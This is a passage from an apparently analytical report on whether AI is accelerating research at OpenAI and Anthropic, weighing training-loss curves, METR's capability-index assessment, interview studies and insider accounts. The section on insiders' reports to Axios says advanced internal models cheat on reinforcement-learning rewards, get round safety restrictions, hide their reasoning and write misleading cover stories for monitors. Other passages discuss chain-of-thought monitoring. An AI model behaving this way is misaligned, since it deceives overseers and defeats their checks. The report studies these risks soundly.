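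Evidence from before the break supports part of gw's account. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used far more than the last. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend with GPT-5 would have used around half of them for three months, and the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve models with less compute, such as reasoning. Epoch's researchers expected the pause to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. They predicted this before anyone had seen the 2026 losses, so it is better evidence than an explanation devised to fit the curve.

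In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, OpenAI similarly described its next flagship model as the product of "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. The announcement is marketing, but OpenAI wrote it more than two months before the argument about the loss curve began.

Computing power alone can lower training loss, as GPT-4.5 shows. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. Some of the fall in early 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached with a larger, more expensive model. If GPT-5.5 needed less compute to reach that level, OpenAI's researchers made progress in efficiency, but a chart of loss against time would not show it. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate efficiency gains from the effect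 of more compute.

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's research advanced steadily but reached its models unevenly, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed ideas and spare chips. The rate should then be close to the average for the whole period. The loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year between March 2023, when GPT-4's was 0.91, and November 2026, when it had reached about 0.76. At that rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half, compared with less than five months at the rate since February. If OpenAI's models reach 0.70 by the summer of 2027, a backlog will be a much less convincing explanation, although a further increase in compute could produce the same result.

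### AI assistance

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says in a footnote that the steep acceleration of 2026 came mainly from long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly from automation. The company also says there that AI has already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models.

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI knows what went into each training run. Pachocki was also arguing for limits on AI development, partly because automated research could become very fast. Claiming a larger role for automation would have strengthened his case, so the attribution is more credible because he didn't. But a company also has reasons to credit its own strategy and its spending on chips. The statement contains no numbers, so "partly" could mean anything from a trivial share to nearly half.

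That range gives a rough factor for how much AI sped up the fall in loss. The annual fall grew from 0.022 to 0.156, an increase of 0.134. If AI was responsible for a tenth of this increase, the loss would have fallen by 0.143 a year without it, and AI made the fall about 1.1 times as fast. If AI was responsible for half, the factor is about 1.75. OpenAI's attribution is therefore compatible with AI having sped up progress on this measure by a factor of at most about 1.75, far below seven. The calculation simplifies by treating equal falls in loss as equal amounts of progress.

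The timing also makes it unlikely that AI was the main cause of the acceleration's start. The research behind the first improved models took place in 2025 or earlier, with the AI systems of that time. Those systems were poor at improving training methods, judging by METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six public models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of this small model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made about 33 times faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no progress that survived checking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1 per cent.

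The experiment is a limited guide to what happens at OpenAI. Agents there work alongside researchers who can reject bad ideas, and do engineering that the speedrun doesn't test, such as finding faults in a large training run. METR (2026) notes that agents have so far done better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so they may have helped with many small tasks without finding the main improvements. This would fit what OpenAI's pretraining researchers reported, as they credited Codex with a part in their main ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra but not for GPT-6 Astra.

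AI assistance more plausibly caused the later part of the fall than the break itself. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration there. OpenAI had agents of comparable ability by the summer of 2026. But the two companies may have accelerated for different reasons, and METR based its conclusion on information that it doesn't have about OpenAI's training runs.

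### Why a steeper curve does not identify self-improvement

Self-improvement means that one model helps produce a better one, which then helps more. A falling training loss doesn't establish that this is happening, because it measures only the quality of the resulting model. Better ideas, more chips or better data can produce the same fall, whether or not a model helped supply them.

GPT-3.5 became widely known when ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a loss 0.08 lower. Measured by those dates, the loss fell at about 0.28 a year, which is faster than in 2026, even though AI could do very little AI research at the time. Part of that rate is an effect of the release dates, since OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. The rest came from people's work and a larger training run.

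A single new method can also break a trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's ECI scores started growing roughly twice as fast in the second half of that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. The loss on OpenAI's chart hardly moved in the same period, because reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its predictions of the next token.

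In 2026, by contrast, the loss started to fall seven times as fast, but since August 2025 OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier as a whole. If AI research had also sped up sevenfold, one would expect a bigger effect on what the models can do. Post-training may take time to make full use of a better base model, and benchmarks may miss some of the gain. Even so, a loss curve by itself is a poor measure of the speed of research as a whole.

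The shape of the curve after the break doesn't settle the question either. If AI help were compounding, each improvement should come faster than the last, and the curve should keep getting steeper. Cotra and colleagues fitted a straight line to the period after the break, and a few models over nine months are too few to show whether a bend would fit better. Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on this dataset, either. Some code is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and progress will seem to slow as models approach that floor. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that smaller falls in loss near the floor will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The curve could therefore flatten even if research were compounding.

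OpenAI could separate the causes with records it presumably has. For each base model, it could publish when pretraining started and ended, how much compute it used, and the loss per character on several datasets. It could also train some small models with the 2025 methods and others with the 2026 methods, using the same amount of compute, to show how much of the fall in loss came from better methods. It would then have to trace the most important methods to the people or models that proposed and tested them. Only this last step bears directly on self-improvement, and it is the most difficult because an idea may come out of a long exchange between a researcher and an agent.

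### The forecast for 2027 and the proposed limits

Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow. He writes that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, because good ideas in deep learning are often simple and researchers have overlooked some of them for years. He compares this with mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

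The comparison supports the idea that progress can be sudden. It gives less support to the idea that progress can be fast because, as with Patel's analogy with mathematics, a training method takes far longer to check than a proof. Pachocki also places the avalanche in the future. By his account, the steep curve of 2026 came before AI had begun to make many fundamental advances of this kind.

He doesn't expect AI's help with safety research to keep up with that acceleration, so he proposes shared limits. Developers would agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, that none of them would pass until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define the required progress in advance, for example as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software or people read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. An industry standard would set the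 first limit and, eventually, a procedure for setting later ones.

A limit on loss would apply as soon as a base model existed, so it would cover internal models that a rule about public releases would miss. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it would also work better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But a company could stay above the agreed loss and still make its models much more capable through reasoning and other post-training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

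Comparing companies would also be difficult because they use different tokenizers, training data and test sets. A loss of 0.75 on OpenAI's code has no direct equivalent at Google. Mowshowitz would at first accept a separate series from each company, since the change from one model to the next matters most, and he has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. METR has seen Anthropic's loss curve, but outsiders can't compare its values with OpenAI's. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the limits when Pachocki proposed them.

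## What Anthropic's capability index and training loss show

METR examined Anthropic's pretraining data as part of an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a chart that shows several unreleased models alongside the public ones on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

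### How Anthropic's index works

Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In its usual form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1 and the model's ability is 10 points above the difficulty, it should score 73 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

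Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added its own benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the two sets, so a Claude model's AECI score can't be compared directly with Epoch's public scores. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how the indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and other agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. If so, a Claude model that improves mainly at coding will rise faster on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

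### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic supplied the data. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but not about the most sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR was therefore independent mainly in how it interpreted the evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models.

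In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

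In one of the published interview quotations, an Anthropic researcher favours a cause other than AI for the acceleration, but the public version identifies it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

AECI is the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to show, and may not be the best METR had. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

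### METR's estimate

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement is a factor of about 2, though it would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

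METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), somewhat below the doubling in Anthropic's safety criterion. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.1, so the doubling is possible but not established. However, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

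Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort.

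### One jump or a steeper trend

In April 2026, Anthropic's capability index seemed to show a single jump. The company had fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rising about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only 1 point above the line, within the usual error. If research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should arguably have benefited too.

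A larger model is the obvious explanation for such a jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos Preview was roughly where one would expect given its size and the time that had passed, and that Anthropic had become able to make good use of a model that large. Anthropic credited people with the gains it could identify. The researchers involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

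Ramez Naam raised a different objection. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the whole industry, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Mowshowitz replied that whatever had held earlier Claude models back on the index should have held Mythos back too, so the break still needed an explanation. Both points can be true, since a company that is catching up may improve unusually fast for a while without the industry's best models improving any faster.

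By November there were enough later models to test whether there had been a single jump. The table compares four accounts of the year from October 2025 to October 2026, using Anthropic's slope of 13.6 points a year and its jump of 5.8 points. It places the jump at 24 February, when staff got Mythos Preview. The factor of 1.63 in the third row comes from a fit by dprkay. The arithmetic is only illustrative, since METR and dprkay each fitted their own lines.

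| Account | Rise in AECI over the year |
|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 13.6 points |
| One jump, then the old slope | 19.4 points |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 24.5 points |
| 1.9 times the old slope from October 2025 | 25.8 points |

A jump alone falls more than 6 points short of METR's trend, but a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope ends up within about 1 point of it. That difference is small, since Opus 4.7 could be 1 point off the index's trend without anyone treating it as significant. The chart therefore makes it much easier to rule out a jump with no change in slope than to distinguish a jump and a moderately steeper slope from METR's trend.

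The choice of account matters more for forecasts than for explaining past results. Anthropic would have to train a still larger model to repeat a jump due to model size, whereas a steeper slope continues for as long as its cause does. Based on the numbers in the table, forecasts from the last two accounts would differ by about 5 points by October 2027.

### The reanalysis by dprkay

dprkay worried that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. One version had no trend lines. Others kept only the public models, only the Opus models, or only the largest family at each date (Opus at first, then Mythos). The last of these avoids comparing a small new model with a large old one, but it also turns the arrival of a larger size into part of the trend.

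In the version with a jump at Mythos, which leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it. This is roughly what dprkay had expected, a substantial jump followed by a moderate acceleration from using Mythos internally. But the steeper slope in the fit begins when Mythos appears, which leaves no time for internal use of Mythos to produce better models. dprkay argues that the graph makes sense only if the acceleration began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

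Another fit places the change in slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, which would be early May if counted from 24 February. The later slope is then 1.69 times the earlier one, almost the same as without the delay, so the data can't show when internal use started to matter. Anthropic's interviews are more helpful on this point. If people made the advances behind Mythos Preview with little help from AI, the jump came before the feedback that dprkay is looking for.

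Leaving out the Mythos models produces the steepest recent line, 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Smaller models that started 3 points behind would catch up in about five months. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would let them improve quickly even if frontier research had not sped up. Distillation can only be part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 and an unreleased model called Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

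METR's statement about compute doesn't fully rule out a jump due to model size either. Total training compute can grow at its usual rate while a company uses more of it for one large model and less for the others. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the old compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Outsiders can't check this because the compute figures aren't public.

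dprkay also lists causes that have nothing to do with AI assistance. Anthropic has been hiring, and two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mention this, one of them as the biggest factor. Reinforcement learning may have taken a growing share of training compute, a change that can't go on for ever. The scores also have wide error bars, and an index built from benchmarks may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

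dprkay's tentative conclusion is that METR is right about a factor of about 2 today, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5. This fits METR's own view that AI's contribution has grown. It would also mean that the trend is made of successive straight lines, each steeper than the last. That would be faster than exponential growth in the length of task that a model can complete, since a steady rise in the index already corresponds to exponential growth.

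### What the unreleased models add

METR's chart includes unreleased models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and one labelled "Unreleased 2022". The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed Model 2's training run in July, Model 3's in August–September and Model 4's in September–October. dprkay assumes that Model 4 is Mythos-sized, mostly because of its timing and high score.

Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date on the chart with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair is two checkpoints of the same pretrained model. A gain of that size takes about three weeks at 29 points a year, compared with a little over six weeks at the old rate of 13.6.

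The three-week gap measures the difference in ability between the internal and public models, not how long Anthropic's staff had sole use of the internal ones. A company can use a model internally for six months and be only three weeks' progress ahead of the version it sells. If dprkay is right about the pairs, the gap comes from what Anthropic did after pretraining, such as extra reinforcement learning, and not from an unreleased generation of base models. Model 4 could be different, because it came later and has no public counterpart of the same date in dprkay's account.

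Including the unreleased models changes the slope only modestly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae writes that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it added newer models that were still unreleased. Both values are well inside METR's confidence interval, so the difference is not statistically clear. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a step up at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress (the second row of the table above), but that the longer series with the internal models does not.

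METR also studies public models. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder for METR to measure. Outsiders can therefore see the general trend, even if they can't see how capable the latest unreleased models are.

As on OpenAI's loss chart, the line would look too steep if the chart placed public models at their release and internal models at an earlier stage. If the mismatch were six weeks, the last twelve months on the chart would represent 13.5 months of progress, and a measured factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.7, the same as the figure without the newest internal models. The shared dates of Model 2 and the early Model 3 are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that METR dated each pair in the same way.

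Including only the most successful of Anthropic's exploratory versions would also make the series rise faster than including them all. A fair comparison would be between each period's best internal model and the previous period's. But the unreleased models that the press and dprkay describe are all from the past few months, except for the 2022 model.

Anthropic's researchers can also detect a change sooner than outsiders can. At 1.9 times the old slope, scores rise above the old trend by about 1 additional point each month. If single scores are often 2 points off, even the researchers would need a couple of months to notice the difference, and outsiders would also have to wait for the public release. The published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz puts the estimate in the September system card for Opus 5.5 at 1.5 or more. It was followed by 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and METR's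 1.9 in November.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration under way at the time. METR reached this view in November, when it also knew how later models had scored, so the change may not have been obvious in July.

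### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

OpenAI's training loss describes a base model before post-training, while Anthropic's index, AECI, measures what the finished model can do. OpenAI's loss curve became seven times steeper and Anthropic's index 1.9 times steeper, but because the measures differ, this is not evidence that OpenAI sped up more. OpenAI's ratio is large partly because its loss had hardly changed for years while its models improved through reasoning, an improvement that an index like AECI would have counted.

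Anthropic now has a published loss curve too. Co-founder Jared Kaplan released it on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also compares the company with OpenAI. Two loss curves are easier to compare than a loss curve and an index, but differences in tokenizers and test data still prevent a direct comparison of their levels.

Even the rates are hard to compare, because a dataset with more unpredictable text has a higher minimum loss and leaves less room for improvement. The date of a bend in the trend is more useful, since changing the units doesn't move it. METR measures Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, and its best fit for OpenAI's loss puts the bend in February 2026. These dates can't show which company accelerated first, because they come from different measures and the October date is the start of a comparison period rather than the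 result of a fit.

Training loss and AECI together could show where Anthropic's acceleration came from. If the loss had kept falling at its old rate while the index steepened, the cause would probably be post-training. If both had steepened, better or larger base models would be a likely cause. But that would not show that AI was responsible, because OpenAI and Anthropic both began to make good use of larger base models around this time.

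Epoch's public index allows the most direct comparison because it scores both companies' models on one scale, but it lacks the internal models. OpenAI's own version of that index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, well below the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line on Anthropic's index (AECI). Since AECI contains mostly Anthropic's own tests, nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the difference comes from faster progress and how much from the choice of tests. The companies could find out by scoring each other's unreleased models on a shared set of private benchmarks, or by letting an outside group such as METR do it.

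## What researchers and company employees say about withholding models

Scores for a few unreleased models are now public, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether companies will keep releasing their best models, so they depend on what researchers and employees say. Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers about this in August and September 2025. On 24 November 2026, Axios published accounts from people who know about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

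### The interview study

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk. They found seven through papers on self-improving AI and automated research, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one of those companies. The remaining 14 worked at universities, other firms and non-profits.

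The interviewers asked participants whether organisations would deploy AI models that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models in-house, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or what governments did. "Internal" generally meant closed to the public and to customers, though a government might still have access.

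The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 17 out of 25 participants who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. This is a weaker prediction, since a company can hold back more of its models and still release others. Even so, the counts don't quite match, because the ten and the six add up to only 16. Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories, and Field and colleagues did not calculate how often two readers would have agreed on the sorting.

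The participants were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a result of ten out of 20 would be compatible with anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent of all such researchers expecting companies to withhold these models. The study is better evidence that this expectation was not unusual in 2025 than that most researchers shared it.

### Reasons to keep a model in-house

The most common argument, made in 12 interviews, was that a model good at AI research would also help competitors if they could buy it. Anthropic's prospectus for its autumn 2026 stock market flotation shows how much a company may think is at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company with such a plan has reason to use its best model internally,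 but it can do so while also selling the model. Withholding the model adds an advantage only if competitors would gain something they don't already have, so the argument is weak unless the company has a clear lead.

Limited computing power came up in ten interviews. A former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling access would pay better than research only if customers paid more than ten times the cost of the computing. This ratio can't hold for every chip, because a company will do its most valuable research first, and at some point customers will pay more for the next $100,000 of computing than the remaining research is worth. Withholding the newest model also frees no chips if customers use an older model that costs as much to run.

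Interviewees raised concerns about security and the spread of capabilities in six interviews, including that rivals would distil a public model and that users would not handle the technology responsibly. Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos in April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called Mythos the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky to release, and thought the decision could pay off in the long run. Restricting a model can keep it from hackers, deny it to competitors and improve a company's reputation, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the decision alone.

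### Reasons to release it

Money was the main argument for release and came up in ten interviews. Only four people predicted public release, so at least six of those who mentioned money did not expect it to lead to that outcome. A startup founder disagreed with them. He thought that researchers worry about superintelligence while their employers worry about raising another $20 billion every year, which requires growing revenue.

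Anthropic could afford to hold back one model for several months, but holding back every new model for years would be much harder to finance. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and contractual obligations of $895.4 billion. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the obligations equal more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic also warns investors that its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But Mowshowitz adds that the company has $131 billion in hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

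Competition is also an argument for release. Some participants thought no company could afford to withhold a model while its rivals were selling theirs. Once a rival has released an equally good model, a company that withholds its own loses customers without keeping the technology from anyone.

Participants in seven interviews brought up governments. One company researcher expected the FBI to raid any developer that kept such a system to itself, while others imagined gradual regulation. Participants in six interviews mentioned business models and culture, including Meta's tradition of publishing its models' weights. Participants in four argued that outside customers could create more value than the company could alone. A frontier-company researcher said that developers have a strong incentive to trade because they know far less about every other field than about AI. Participants in three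 interviews doubted that a lead would last, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries.

### Selling a weaker model

A company can avoid choosing between releasing a model and withholding it by keeping the model and selling a smaller one distilled from it. The participant who described this most clearly was a PhD student, who was inferring as an outsider what companies would find profitable.

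Anthropic has since done something similar without a smaller model, by restricting Mythos to selected users and giving the public Fable, which has extra safeguards. Other models, such as Model 2 and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, were simply not released, but both companies have continued to release strong models. So far, events fit the answers of the six participants who said "it depends" at least as well as those of the ten who expected companies to keep such models in-house. This only partly tests their predictions, because the question was about models that significantly speed up AI research, and people still disagree about how much today's models do so.

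### What insiders told Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who say many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely, because the models have become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

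Her sources said that more capable models are better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking it.

People at both companies and in the wider research community are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Another proposal is to offer outsiders limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Researchers cited in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* say that even testing and using such models internally carries risks.

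Of these proposals, a halt to training would slow AI-assisted research directly, but an end to public releases would slow it only if the company ran short of money.

The companies' replies also concern different parts of the process. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, though they need not slow its research. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model, and a delay at that stage directly affects the research loop. Its prospectus appears to describe the same delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Neither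 company disputed in its reply that it has much stronger models in-house.

Mills gives no benchmark scores, test records or dates of internal use, and doesn't say how much more powerful the unreleased models are. She quotes at length one unnamed researcher, who expects models smarter than people to succeed in tricking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* also notes that the employees are anonymous. Readers can't tell how many of the sources work at either company, have used the models themselves, or want training to stop.

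### How far to trust the testimony

People inside a company can reliably report that a debate exists there, but they are less reliable on how common each opinion is. Employees who think their company is being reckless have a reason to talk to a reporter that contented colleagues lack. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news report but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees.

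The sources may not be independent either. If 20 employees have read the same alarming test result on an internal message board, their accounts are good evidence of the mood among staff but amount to only one piece of evidence about the model. Some may never have used the model, since OpenAI restricted access to its long-horizon model even among its own employees.

Published scores offer a partial check on the claim that unreleased models are "far more powerful". On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were only about three weeks of progress ahead of their public counterparts. The sources could have been thinking of newer models, such as Model 4, or of particular skills, such as mathematics, where unreleased models have produced striking results. A model can also be much harder to control without being much better at research. Still, the phrase is too vague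 to support an estimate of the lead in months.

Employees of both companies also have financial interests, though it is hard to say how these affect their statements. Investors may be drawn to a company that talks of extraordinary models but frightened off if it says it can't sell them. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a partisan account of the Axios report, repeats the charge that such warnings serve to shut out competitors. That motive would better explain a call for limits on the whole industry than a proposal to withhold one's own products, which would reduce the company's sales.

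Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about refusals. An employee who thinks commercial pressure is outweighing caution may go to the press to counter it. The employee's account can still be true, but this motive affects which facts a reporter hears.

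Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that Anthropic's models contribute to the company's own research, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. The warning broadly agrees with the anonymous accounts, and it is useful because the company put its name to it. However, companies list many possible dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that something could happen is much weaker evidence than a report that it has happened.

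The people interviewed in 2025 had less reason to campaign, but they also knew less. Fourteen of the 25 had never been employed by a frontier company, so they were guessing about those companies' decisions. The seven current employees were research scientists, who don't normally set release policy. All 25 were interviewed months before Mythos Preview existed. Their reasons remain more useful than their forecasts, because outsiders can compare the reasons with what companies later did and earned.

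### If companies stopped releasing their best models

Whether release dates would still be informative depends on how a company decides what to release. Suppose its best internal model improves by 15 ECI points a year, and research then doubles in speed, raising that rate to 30. The table shows how fast its public models would improve under four policies, once each pattern has settled. The numbers are illustrative.

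| Release policy | Public growth per year at the old speed | Public growth per year at the doubled speed |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model three months late | 15 points | 30 points |
| Sell a version always 10 points weaker | 15 points | 30 points |
| Release just enough to match a rival that improves by 15 points a year | 15 points | 15 points |
| Release nothing above a fixed level of ability | 0 points | 0 points |

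When a company delays releases or releases distilled models, outsiders can still see how fast it is progressing, but not its current position. Under the other two policies, public models contain no information about its research. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which policy a company was following, because three of the four produce the same public record when research proceeds at the old speed.

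A change in release policy would also mislead outsiders. If a company had been releasing every model after three months and then imposed a fixed ceiling, it would seem to stop improving, but after a year at the doubled speed its staff would be more than 30 points ahead of the public. To outsiders, the company would look as if it had run out of research ideas or paused its research for safety. A forecasting researcher in the interview study suggested treating widespread internal-only use of very advanced systems as in itself a sign of fast progress. That would be reasonable if companies withheld models mainly for research advantage, but the Axios sources describe a different motive, and a company worried about control might also be slowing down.

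If a company sold answers to scientific questions but not access to the model behind them, outsiders could record when new abilities first appeared. But they could not run standard benchmarks on the model, so a public index such as Epoch's could not include it.

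## What laws, risk reports and outside inspectors reveal

A company that withholds a model from customers may still have to report on it to governments. California, New York and the European Union all have rules on risks from models that companies use internally. Lawmakers wrote these rules to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, and none requires a company to disclose how fast its research is going. But a regulator could infer a good deal about that speed from knowing which models a company uses, when it started using them and what it uses them for.

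### What the laws require

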